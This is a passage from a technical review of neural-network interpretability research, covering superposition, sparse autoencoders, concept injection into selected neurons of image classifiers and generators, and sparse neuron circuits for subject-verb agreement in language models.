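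The number of neurons needed varied with the kind of concept and the task. When the task was deciding whether a picture showed a concept, accuracy levelled off at about 15 neurons for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. When the task was marking where the concept appeared, performance peaked at 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These counts are rough because Fong and Vedaldi chose neurons by the size of their weights, which can favour neurons that only cancel noise.

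Many neurons were each the best choice for several concepts. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15 per cent of neurons were each the best at marking at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable there, since the layer has 64 neurons and the test included 682 concepts, or nearly 11 per neuron. Concepts that share a neuron can also be related. One neuron in the last layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detects the torso of a grazing animal.

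### More features than neurons

A layer therefore seems to have too few neurons to give each concept its own. The same limit applies to perpendicular directions, because a layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ of them. In superposition, a layer stores more than $n$ features as overlapping directions. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. Elhage and colleagues admit that this definition is slightly circular.

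They demonstrated superposition in very small networks. Each input is a list $x$ of artificial features, which are zero most of the time and otherwise take a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer neurons, $h$, and tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error of the recovered features, weighted by each feature's importance.

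When a network had five features to represent and only two neurons, which features it stored depended on how often they were present. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and discarded the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored the four most important ones in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

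A simpler case shows why rarity matters. Suppose one neuron has to store two features, each of which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance $I \le 1$. If the network stores only the first, it makes an error whenever the second is present, so its average error, weighted by importance, is $Ip$.

Alternatively, the first feature can set the neuron to 1 and the second can set it to −1. If only the first is present, the readout for the second is −1, and the ReLU turns this into the correct answer, 0. The network makes a mistake only when both features are present, because they then cancel and it misses both. This costs $(1 + I)p^2$ on average, so superposition is better when

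$$p < \frac{I}{1 + I}$$

Two equally important features should therefore share the neuron if each is present less than half the time. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, they should share only if $p$ is below 9 per cent. Without the ReLU, the readout of −1 would be an error, and sharing would never help. In their own version of this experiment, Elhage and colleagues found sharp boundaries between discarding a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension.

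Which features occur together also matters. Features that never appeared in the same input tended to get opposite directions, while features that always appeared together got perpendicular ones when there were enough dimensions. This could explain why polysemantic neurons combine unrelated features. Korean text and academic citations rarely appear in the same passage, so using one neuron for both adds little error.

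These first networks have no privileged basis, since any rotation of $h$ works equally well. Elhage and colleagues therefore also applied a ReLU to the stored activations. They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When they were present between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the other two. At 4 per cent or less, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

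So one layer can contain both dedicated and polysemantic neurons, and an important, common feature is more likely to have its own neuron. This result comes from the best of 1,000 networks trained for each setting, and it's unclear how much of it applies to real networks. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a review, finds some support for it in experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, where early layers stored many features in superposition and middle layers had some dedicated neurons. The review mentions a competing explanation, that polysemantic neurons can arise by accident from noise and regularisation during training.

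### Three features in two neurons

Distributed encoding doesn't require superposition. In the rotated layer with stripes and manes, both concepts were spread over two neurons, but their directions were perpendicular, so adding the whole stripes direction left the reading for manes unchanged. With only two neurons, a third feature's direction can't be perpendicular to both of the others.

If three features are equally rare and equally important, the best way to store them in two neurons is at angles of 120 degrees:

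$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A feature's readout is the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. When only feature 2 is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), so feature 2 has a readout of 1 and the other two have readouts of −0.5, which a ReLU would turn into 0. The table shows how intervening on the layer changes these readouts before any ReLU.

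| Intervention while feature 2 is present | Activations | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Set neuron 1 to 0 | (0, 0.87) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Set neuron 1 to 1 | (1, 0.87) | 1 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Add feature 1's whole direction | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Feature 1 lies exactly along neuron 1's axis, but changing this neuron also affects feature 2's readout. When feature 2 is present without feature 1, zeroing the neuron removes a quarter of feature 2's readout. Setting the neuron to 1, its usual value when only feature 1 is present, adds feature 1 but leaves feature 2 with only a quarter of its readout.

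Adding feature 1's whole direction does less damage than setting neuron 1 to 1, because it moves the neuron from −0.5 to 0.5 and keeps feature 2's contribution instead of overwriting it. But feature 2 still loses half its readout, and feature 1 reaches only half its normal strength. To bring feature 1 up to 1, we would have to add 1.5 times its direction, which gives the same activations as setting neuron 1 to 1.

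The network also computes the activations (0.5, 0.87) when an input actually contains both features, so the interference is part of the network's own encoding. Training leaves this interference in place because the two features seldom occur together, but someone who adds a concept to an input may deliberately create that rare combination.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, which leaves far more room for superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so adding one feature may disturb each of the others only slightly, though many small disturbances can add up. Interference can also affect the weights that connect features, which Olah, Turner and Conerly consider a central obstacle to describing how a model behaves in general and not just on one example (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025).

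### Describing a layer by features instead of neurons

If a layer stores features in superposition, one can try to recover their directions from the activations. Sparse autoencoders do this without any labels for the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of another network, and it describes each list of activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

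$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(a)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Each $f_i(a)$ is a weighted sum of the neurons followed by a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, so that only a few features are active at a time.

This penalty makes the problem solvable. When there are more directions than neurons, as in the two-neuron layer above with its three directions, many different sums produce the same activations. If we know that only a few features are active, often only one of those sums is plausible.

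Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model, using activations from 8 billion data points. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerned one with 4,096. One of its features responds to Arabic script, and no single neuron corresponds to it. Activating the feature made the model produce Arabic text. *Towards Monosemanticity* also describes a feature for Hebrew script that was not active in any of the examples that most strongly activated each neuron. Someone who studied the neurons through those examples, as researchers often do, would not have found it.

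The Arabic feature is simple to describe as one direction but complicated to describe in terms of neurons. Changing a few neurons should be least effective for features like this, and moving along a direction should work better. The evidence also goes beyond a probe result, because the autoencoder learned the direction without using the model's outputs, and the change in those outputs was a separate test.

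The number of features in a layer is harder to establish. An autoencoder with more features available splits broad features into narrower ones. One autoencoder had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The count therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size the researcher chose. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is really composed of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description.

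### A search for single-concept neurons

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to know whether searching the neurons directly is sometimes enough. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) tried this on TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model predicted four outcomes for emergency patients, such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. The concepts were diagnostic codes, and the neurons were the 192 coordinates of each of the model's 12 layers, 2,304 in total.

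For every neuron and concept, they first measured mutual information, which is how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether the patient has the diagnosis. The neuron's surprisal for that concept is

$$-\log\left(\text{share of neurons with at least as much information about the concept}\right)$$

A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts tested. A selectivity of 1 would mean that the neuron stands out for one concept only. Most neurons didn't stand out for any diagnosis. Knauer and Rodner then selected the pair with the best balance of the two measures for each prediction task:

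| Task | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | No |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | No |

No neuron in the study had a selectivity above 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells. The surprisals also show that a neuron's selectivity implies little about how much information other neurons carry. The most selective neuron had a surprisal of 6.13, which means it ranked fifth out of 2,304, so four others carried at least as much information about congenital malformations. Of the four selected neurons, only the one for critical outcomes ranked first for its concept, and it was the least selective.

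As with concept cells in patients, a neuron's measured selectivity also depends on which concepts were tested. A neuron could score 0.73 and still respond strongly to something that has no diagnostic code.

### Training neurons to carry single concepts

The task a network is trained on affects how well its neurons match concepts. Bau and colleagues found more detectors in networks trained to recognise places than in networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors. Neurons thus tended to match concepts that helped with the task.

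Training methods also affected the number of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily while learning. Removing dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, led to more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.

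Adding neurons increased the number of concepts detected only up to a point. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 neurons and simplified the layers after it, many more detectors emerged and the network's accuracy stayed almost the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of different concepts. If a shortage of neurons were the only thing keeping concepts from getting their own neurons, that number might have kept rising, but the network may also have run out of concepts useful for its task, or the dataset may have lacked labels for the new ones.

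A more direct approach is to force activations to be sparse. Bricken and colleagues tried this in language models, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Many neurons were still polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, is present. Each feature determines the next word. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts that word with certainty but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Language models learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct word. The average loss is

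$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron instead switches on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. So training favours the neuron that combines two features, even though nothing is in superposition. Under a squared-error loss, both arrangements would have a loss of 0.5. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture alone would not make every neuron of a language model stand for one thing, which was one reason they turned to sparse autoencoders.

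Their argument is about models trained only to predict the next word. Concept bottleneck models, which have one neuron per concept, avoid the problem by also training on concept labels. The main drawback is the need for those labels. Lee and colleagues describe newer versions that take their concepts from a knowledge base, from 20,000 common English words or from the language model GPT-3. CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space, then estimates how strongly each concept is present in a picture, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand. The list of concepts still has to be chosen before training.

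## Changing a concept through selected neurons in image models

In a concept bottleneck model, a researcher who wants to add a concept knows which neuron to change. In an ordinary network, she first has to find the neurons that encode the concept and then decide what values to give them. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's concept injection method does both with a few hundred labelled images, without changing the network's weights.

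### How concept injection works

A neuron here is any single activation in the network, so each channel of a convolutional layer contains one neuron for every position in the image. The method has four steps:

1. Collect pictures with the concept and pictures without it, usually 200 of each, and record every neuron's activations. Keep a fifth of the pictures for validation.
2. Score each neuron from 0 to 1 for how well its activations separate the two sets.
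3. Select the neurons whose score exceeds a threshold, change them, and count the validation pictures for which the network then gives the right output. Lower the threshold step by step until 15 more neurons bring no improvement, and keep the best set.
4. To add the concept to a new picture, set each selected neuron to its median activation on the pictures with the concept. To remove the concept, use the median on the pictures without it.

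The ranking in step 2 depends only on the activations. Step 3 uses the network's output to determine how far down the ranking the selection goes.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared three scores. One is the accuracy of a linear classifier that receives only this neuron's activation, so it amounts to a threshold. Another is the rank correlation between the activation and the concept's presence. This can't exceed about 0.87 even if the neuron separates the two sets perfectly, because the activations all differ while the labels take only two values. The last score measures how little the neuron's two distributions overlap:

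$$r = 1 - \int \min\big(f_{\text{present}}(x),\ f_{\text{absent}}(x)\big)\,dx$$

Here $f_{\text{present}}$ and $f_{\text{absent}}$ are the estimated probability densities of the activation with and without the concept. The value of $r$ is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With sets of equal size, the best possible guess from the activation is right with probability $(1 + r)/2$. For example, a neuron that allows 97.7 per cent accuracy has an $r$ of 0.95.

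The overlap score can also be high for a neuron when no single threshold on its activation reliably separates pictures with the concept from those without it. Suppose the activation is close to 0 on pictures without the concept, close to −2 on half the pictures with it, and close to 2 on the other half. The overlap score is nearly 1, but a single threshold sorts only 75 per cent of the pictures correctly. Step 4 doesn't suit such a neuron, because the median of its "present" values may be about 0, the same as its "absent" value.

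### Results on the trains

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran their main tests on a network that recognises type A trains, which are either empty trains or war trains (those with both a reinforced car and a passenger car). They picked four concepts relevant to type A and four irrelevant ones. Individually, the 20 best neurons for each relevant concept detected it with an average accuracy of 97 to 99 per cent. For three of the irrelevant concepts, the average was only 60 to 67 per cent. The fourth, "mixed train", reached 84 per cent, perhaps because every mixed train has a passenger car.

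They then injected the relevant concepts and used the ontology to determine the expected output. For instance, adding a reinforced car to a train that has a passenger car should make the train type A. With median activations, the overlap score and the classifier score both led to the expected output on 98.0 per cent of test pictures, but the overlap score needed 16 neurons on average and the classifier score 26. The rank correlation did so on 92.2 per cent. Using the most common activation instead gave slightly worse results with every score.

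The table shows how often the output was as expected, using the overlap score and medians:

| Concept | Neurons changed | Concept added, output should stay | Concept added, output should change | Concept removed, output should stay | Concept removed, output should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
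| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| War train | 11 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The main evidence comes from the columns where the output should change, because an injection that had no effect would score close to 0 there and nearly 100 per cent in the columns where the output should stay the same. The lowest figure in the columns where it should change is 91.0 per cent. The selected neurons were sufficient to add each concept on nearly all of these pictures. They were also necessary as a group to keep it, though each individual neuron may not have been.

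Changing a concept through 11 to 21 of about 2 million neurons is less remarkable than those figures suggest. Most of the 2 million are probably positions in convolutional layers, whereas most of the selected neurons were in the fully connected layers at the end, with the more abstract concepts in the later ones. Information from the picture can reach the output only through these layers, so a concept can be overwritten there without changing its copies in earlier layers.

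Too few or too many neurons gave worse results, but the exact number wasn't critical. For "empty train", the ten best sets had between 13 and 26 neurons.

### More neurons to change a concept than to read it

Some of these concepts could be read from far fewer neurons than injection changed. In the mapping-network experiments, Input Reduce kept two neurons for "empty train", four for "war train" and four for "has a reinforced car", while injection changed 14, 11 and 18, respectively.

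This comparison is rough because the two papers may not use the same network and neither procedure guarantees the smallest possible set. Input Reduce also searches for the set with the best accuracy, whereas injection adds neurons in order of their individual scores, even if they duplicate one another. A direct test would use one network and inject a concept into only the neurons that Input Reduce kept.

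*On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2023) provides better evidence, from an earlier version of the method tested on the same four concepts. The paper also tested an alternative to medians, in which a probe was trained on the concept neurons and new activations were computed to change the probe's prediction. This gave the expected output on only 65 to 87 per cent of pictures, depending on the concept, compared with 93 to nearly 100 per cent for medians. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest that the concept neurons are redundant, so the probe learns to rely on a few of them and the method leaves most of the others unchanged. The gap was smaller in the 2025 experiments, with 89.7 per cent for the probe and 98.0 per cent for medians when the overlap score was used.

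The earlier version also shows how much the stopping rule affects the results. Its search stopped lowering the threshold once more than three additional neurons had brought no improvement. For "war train", the overlap score still led to the expected output on 99 per cent of pictures, but the other two scores did so on only about 66 per cent. The test for this concept used three equally large sets of pictures, so 66 per cent would result if injection worked on two sets and failed completely on the third. The search may have stopped too soon for these two scores.

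One 2023 test removed "has a passenger car" from type A trains that should remain type A. Empty trains fit this description and have no passenger car, so the injection should have had no effect. The output stayed correct on only 74.5 per cent of the pictures, which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took as a sign that the network had learned a spurious correlation. The figure in the 2025 table is 99.0 per cent, but the paper no longer limits the test to type A trains, so some of the improvement may come from easier pictures.

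Injection needs little data. With 60 labelled pictures, including those used for validation, it gave the expected output on more than 90 per cent of test pictures. Results stopped improving at around 300 labelled pictures.

### A relation that works in one direction

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also used injection to study how the network relates "empty train" and "has a passenger car", which can't both be true of the same train. When they injected "empty train" into 1,000 pictures of trains with passenger cars, a mapping network's reading for "has a passenger car" changed from present to absent in 95.6 per cent of the pictures. But when they injected "has a passenger car" into 1,000 pictures of empty trains, the reading for "empty train" changed in only 2 per cent.

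They conclude that the network has learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. These two statements are logically equivalent, so the experiment is better understood as showing how one set of neurons affects another. The network may recognise an empty train by the absence of any shape in its wagons, without using the neurons for passenger cars. Training would not have discouraged this, because no picture showed an empty train with a passenger car.

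The 95.6 per cent may also have a less interesting cause, because injection overwrites some of the activations that mapping networks take as input. If the mapping network for passenger cars uses neurons that also belong to the "empty train" set, its output can change even if the injection affects no other neuron. Training the mapping network only on neurons that the injection doesn't overwrite would rule this out.

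In another experiment, they looked at type A trains that the network had wrongly rejected. They selected the pictures in which a mapping network had missed a reinforced car and injected that concept, which corrected the output in 96.1 per cent of these pictures. The same procedure for passenger cars corrected 98.7 per cent. These corrections required knowing that the car was in the picture, so they are more useful for finding the cause of an error than for preventing it.

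### Road signs and dogs

To test injection on photographs, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a network to sort German road signs into four classes: road closed, other prohibitions, the end of all restrictions, and the end of a specific restriction. They changed 43 neurons to inject the concept "has a black band" and got the expected output on 95 to 100 per cent of pictures, depending on the test. Injecting "has a black symbol" took 148 neurons and gave the expected output on 91 to 99 per cent. They suggest that the second concept needed more neurons because prohibition signs carry many different symbols.

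These results are harder to interpret than those for trains. A closed-road sign has neither a band nor a symbol, and the other three classes seem to have a band, a symbol or both. If so, changing either concept always changes the correct class, and neurons that encode the class directly could pass the test. In contrast, some type A trains should stay type A when a concept is removed, so neurons that encode only "type A" would fail. In the 2023 experiments, removing "empty train" or "war train" from such trains left the output correct on about 99 per cent of pictures.

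The last experiment used MobileNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite picked a dog breed at random, the Rhodesian ridgeback, and defined the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" with 98 photographs. They covered the dogs' faces in the validation photographs and then injected the concept into 109 neurons:

| | Faces visible | Faces covered | Faces covered, concept injected |
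|---|---|---|---|
| Correct breed ranked first | 70% | 36% | 64% |
| Correct breed among the top five | 100% | 64% | 88% |

The injection recovered most of the lost accuracy, although ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so 36 and 64 per cent are 18 and 32 photographs. The injection also corrected the predicted breed for 48 per cent of 329 ridgeback photographs that the network had misclassified.

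All these photographs show ridgebacks, so a change that only raised the score for that breed would have done just as well. The experiment included no photographs of other things that should have kept their labels.

The train, sign and dog experiments cover seven concepts, all relevant to the network's task. In the train network, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found no comparably selective neurons for irrelevant concepts, and they don't claim that every concept has such neurons. The networks are also modest in size, and two of the three distinguish only two or four classes.

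### Do selective neurons matter more?

Concept injection ranks neurons by how selectively they respond. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had found that selectivity says little about how much a network depends on a neuron. They measured each neuron's selectivity for classes such as "cat" or "ship":

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

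Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set the neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error increased. In convolutional networks, they treated a whole channel as one neuron.

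In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels mattered no more than others. Measuring the information a neuron carries about all the classes, instead of its selectivity for one, gave similar results.

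This doesn't contradict the train experiments, partly because removing a single neuron does little damage if others encode the same concept. Morcos and colleagues also note that they measured selectivity for classes and that their results may not apply to neurons selective for other features.

They also averaged the damage over all classes, which makes a neuron that matters for only one class look unimportant. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) contrasts their study with one from the same year by Zhou and colleagues, who measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately and found that accuracy on particular classes depends mostly on a few neurons.

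In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 channels in the network's last convolutional layer by how much its accuracy on training pictures fell when they removed each one. The four most important channels for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

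| Channels removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty channels were thus necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. Other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important channels lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Overall accuracy hardly reflects the importance of the 20 channels for ski resorts, since even a complete failure to recognise one class out of 365 would lower it by less than 0.3 points.

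Each of the 512 channels is important to about 14 classes on average, because each of the 365 classes has 20 important channels. Removing the ski-resort channels lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, more than errors on ski resorts alone could account for, so other classes lost some accuracy too.

Bau and colleagues chose these channels by how much damage removing them caused, so the result doesn't show that ranking channels by selectivity would have found the same ones. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tests such a ranking in an audio network. It reports that switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected the recognition of particular genres, while switching off randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

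### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

Changing a concept in a network that generates images has a directly visible effect. The same 2020 paper reports experiments on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn lists of random numbers into realistic images. These experiments continue the work in *GAN Dissection*, a 2019 paper. Each neuron is again a whole channel, and the researchers selected neurons as in *Network Dissection*, by how well their active regions match an object in the image.

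In a GAN trained on pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 channels that best matched trees. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. Buildings stayed intact, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other channels must also help to produce trees. Another GAN, trained on pictures of kitchens, had a channel that matched windows, but the GAN sometimes generated large windows without activating that channel.

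To add a door, they set the 20 channels that best matched doors to high values at a chosen position. A door of a suitable size and style appeared when the position was on a building, especially over an existing window, but almost never when it was on a tree or in the sky. So whether a set of neurons is enough to add a concept depends on the activations of the neurons left unchanged.

Removing a concept is also difficult in newer image generators. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) looked for concept neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They searched its cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence the picture. They scored neurons by using gradients to estimate how much each one affects the match between the picture and the prompt, rather than by measuring selectivity.

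Setting 23 neurons to zero removed the style of Van Gogh, but it also spoiled pictures of unrelated things, such as a realistic man. Setting all 14 neurons for "dog" to zero did not stop the model from generating dogs. Mansi and colleagues conclude that the 23 Van Gogh neurons also served other concepts and that information about dogs is spread across the network. They give a few example pictures but no measurements, so it is unclear how often either failure occurs.

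One method retrains the model's weights and selects the important neurons again at every step, because the selection changes as the model changes. After ten steps of training to remove the Van Gogh style, a score for how strongly the style was present fell from 0.88 to 0.18, and a score for the prompts' other content fell from 0.93 to 0.82. This was much more precise than switching neurons off, but it loses the advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

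### Neurons that respond to noise and neurons that repair it

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) compares selectivity with effect more directly, using SARMAE, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the true brightness of each point by a random factor. A neuron here is an MLP activation, and each of the 12 layers in the model's encoder has 3,072 of them.

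Singh and Krishna generated artificial scenes, added speckle, and measured how much less accurately the model reconstructed the true scene. They then reset selected neurons to the values they had on the clean version of the same scene. Resetting the 36 neurons that responded most selectively to speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse, by 2.5 per cent of the accuracy lost to speckle. Resetting 64 other neurons in the first MLP recovered 44.1 per cent of the lost accuracy.

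They chose the 64 neurons with a score that combines two things, how much speckle changes a neuron and how much the neuron affects the result:

$$s_i = \sum_t \left(a_{it}^{\text{clean}} - a_{it}^{\text{noisy}}\right)\frac{\partial q}{\partial a_{it}}$$

Here $a_{it}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at position $t$, and $q$ is the quality of the reconstruction. The derivative is taken on the noisy image, and the score is averaged over scenes. A neuron scores zero if the reconstruction doesn't depend on it, even if speckle changes it a great deal. In the same layer, 64 neurons chosen only by how much speckle changed them recovered 29.1 per cent, while the combined score recovered 44.7 per cent on the same scenes. Random sets recovered at most about 5 per cent. In deeper layers, with equal numbers of neurons, the combined score recovered 18.8 per cent, while choosing only by how much speckle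 changed the neurons made the reconstruction worse by 3.1 per cent.

Further tests confirmed that the repair didn't depend on the selective neurons. When Singh and Krishna reset the 64 neurons but held the 36 selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5 per cent of the improvement remained. When they instead gave the 64 neurons clean activations from a different scene, changing them by the same amount, the reconstruction got worse. The 64 neurons therefore carry information specific to the scene, while the selective ones mostly respond to the lopsided distribution of brightness that speckle produces.

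In concept injection, a reinforced car is part of what makes a train type A, so a neuron that detects one is a natural place to change the answer. Speckle hides the scene, and a neuron that detects it need not contain any of the hidden information. Concept injection also uses one fixed value per neuron for every picture, while the speckle repair needs the clean version of each scene. But the speckle experiment shows that ranking neurons by selectivity can miss the ones that matter. Concept injection could use a similar combined score by multiplying the difference between a neuron's two medians by the derivative of the output.

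Which neurons to reset also depends on the output being changed. On real radar images with added speckle, resetting the same 64 neurons recovered 28 to 35 per cent of the loss in reconstruction. Resetting them did not clearly improve land-cover classification, but resetting the entire first MLP did.

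## Changing behaviour through a few neurons in language models

In a layer of a language model, researchers can edit the MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention-head outputs or residual stream. How many neurons it takes to change a behaviour depends on which of these they edit, how they rank the neurons and how much they change each one.

### A circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The model should give "are" a higher score than "is" after "The parents", and "like" a higher score than "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They measured the difference between the two verbs' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural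 sentences to find the neurons and 40 more pairs to test them.

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measure how much of the preference is left. They also do the reverse, setting the circuit's own neurons to their averages. Let $m$ be the average preference for the correct verb when only the neurons in brackets keep their own activations. Then

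$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{rest}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, the circuit alone scores it 4.5 points above, and the rest of the model without the circuit scores it 0.5 points above. If the two verbs score equally when every neuron is set to its average, faithfulness is 4.5/5 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.5/5 = 0.1.

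These measures can show when a set of neurons is useful only for detecting a concept. In the layer with 100 noisy copies of a concept, 16 neurons were enough to detect it reliably. But if the output depends on the sum of all 100, those 16 have a faithfulness of only 0.16 and a completeness of 0.84.

Neither measure directly tests injection, in which the neurons outside the set keep the values that fit the original input instead of moving to a neutral average. If the neurons' contributions simply added up, however, faithfulness would predict the result. Suppose the preference for a plural verb is $D$ after a plural subject and $-D$ after a singular one, and the circuit supplies a share $f$ of it. Giving the circuit its plural values in a singular sentence changes the preference to

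$$fD - (1 - f)D = (2f - 1)D$$

so any circuit with a faithfulness above 0.5 would flip the verb. Real networks are not additive, but a faithfulness close to 1 leaves a wide margin.

Arora and colleagues treated MLP activations as neurons and got close to perfect faithfulness and completeness with a circuit of about 200 of them. They count a neuron separately at each word position, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. This is strong evidence that the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the sentences tested, though these follow four simple patterns and concern one grammatical feature.

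### Why the list of neurons matters

Earlier circuit research often treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations one step earlier, after the nonlinearity but before the matrix that maps them to the residual stream. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness and completeness. The reduction was roughly the same in Gemma 2 2B.

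Counting MLP outputs instead of activations can make a circuit look larger. Suppose one MLP neuron responds to plural subjects, and the output matrix turns its activation into the vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The circuit has one member if we count activations but four if we count outputs, and each of those four also receives contributions from every other neuron in the layer. A real MLP output has thousands of coordinates, so one important activation can affect thousands of them.

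Arora and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the nonlinearity gives MLP activations a privileged basis, which MLP outputs lack. Consistent with this, the neurons' estimated effects varied more among the activations and included more extreme values, so the top few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The 768 coordinates that Antverg and Belinkov changed in M-BERT resemble MLP outputs in lacking a privileged basis, which may help to explain the modest success rates in that study.

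The ranking method also affected the size of the circuit. Like Singh and Krishna in their work on radar images, Arora and colleagues multiplied the difference in a neuron's activation by a derivative. They used the difference between the singular and plural versions of a sentence, and the derivative of the preference. At first they calculated the derivative with Integrated Gradients, which averages it over several steps between the neuron's two values. With this method, circuits of MLP neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

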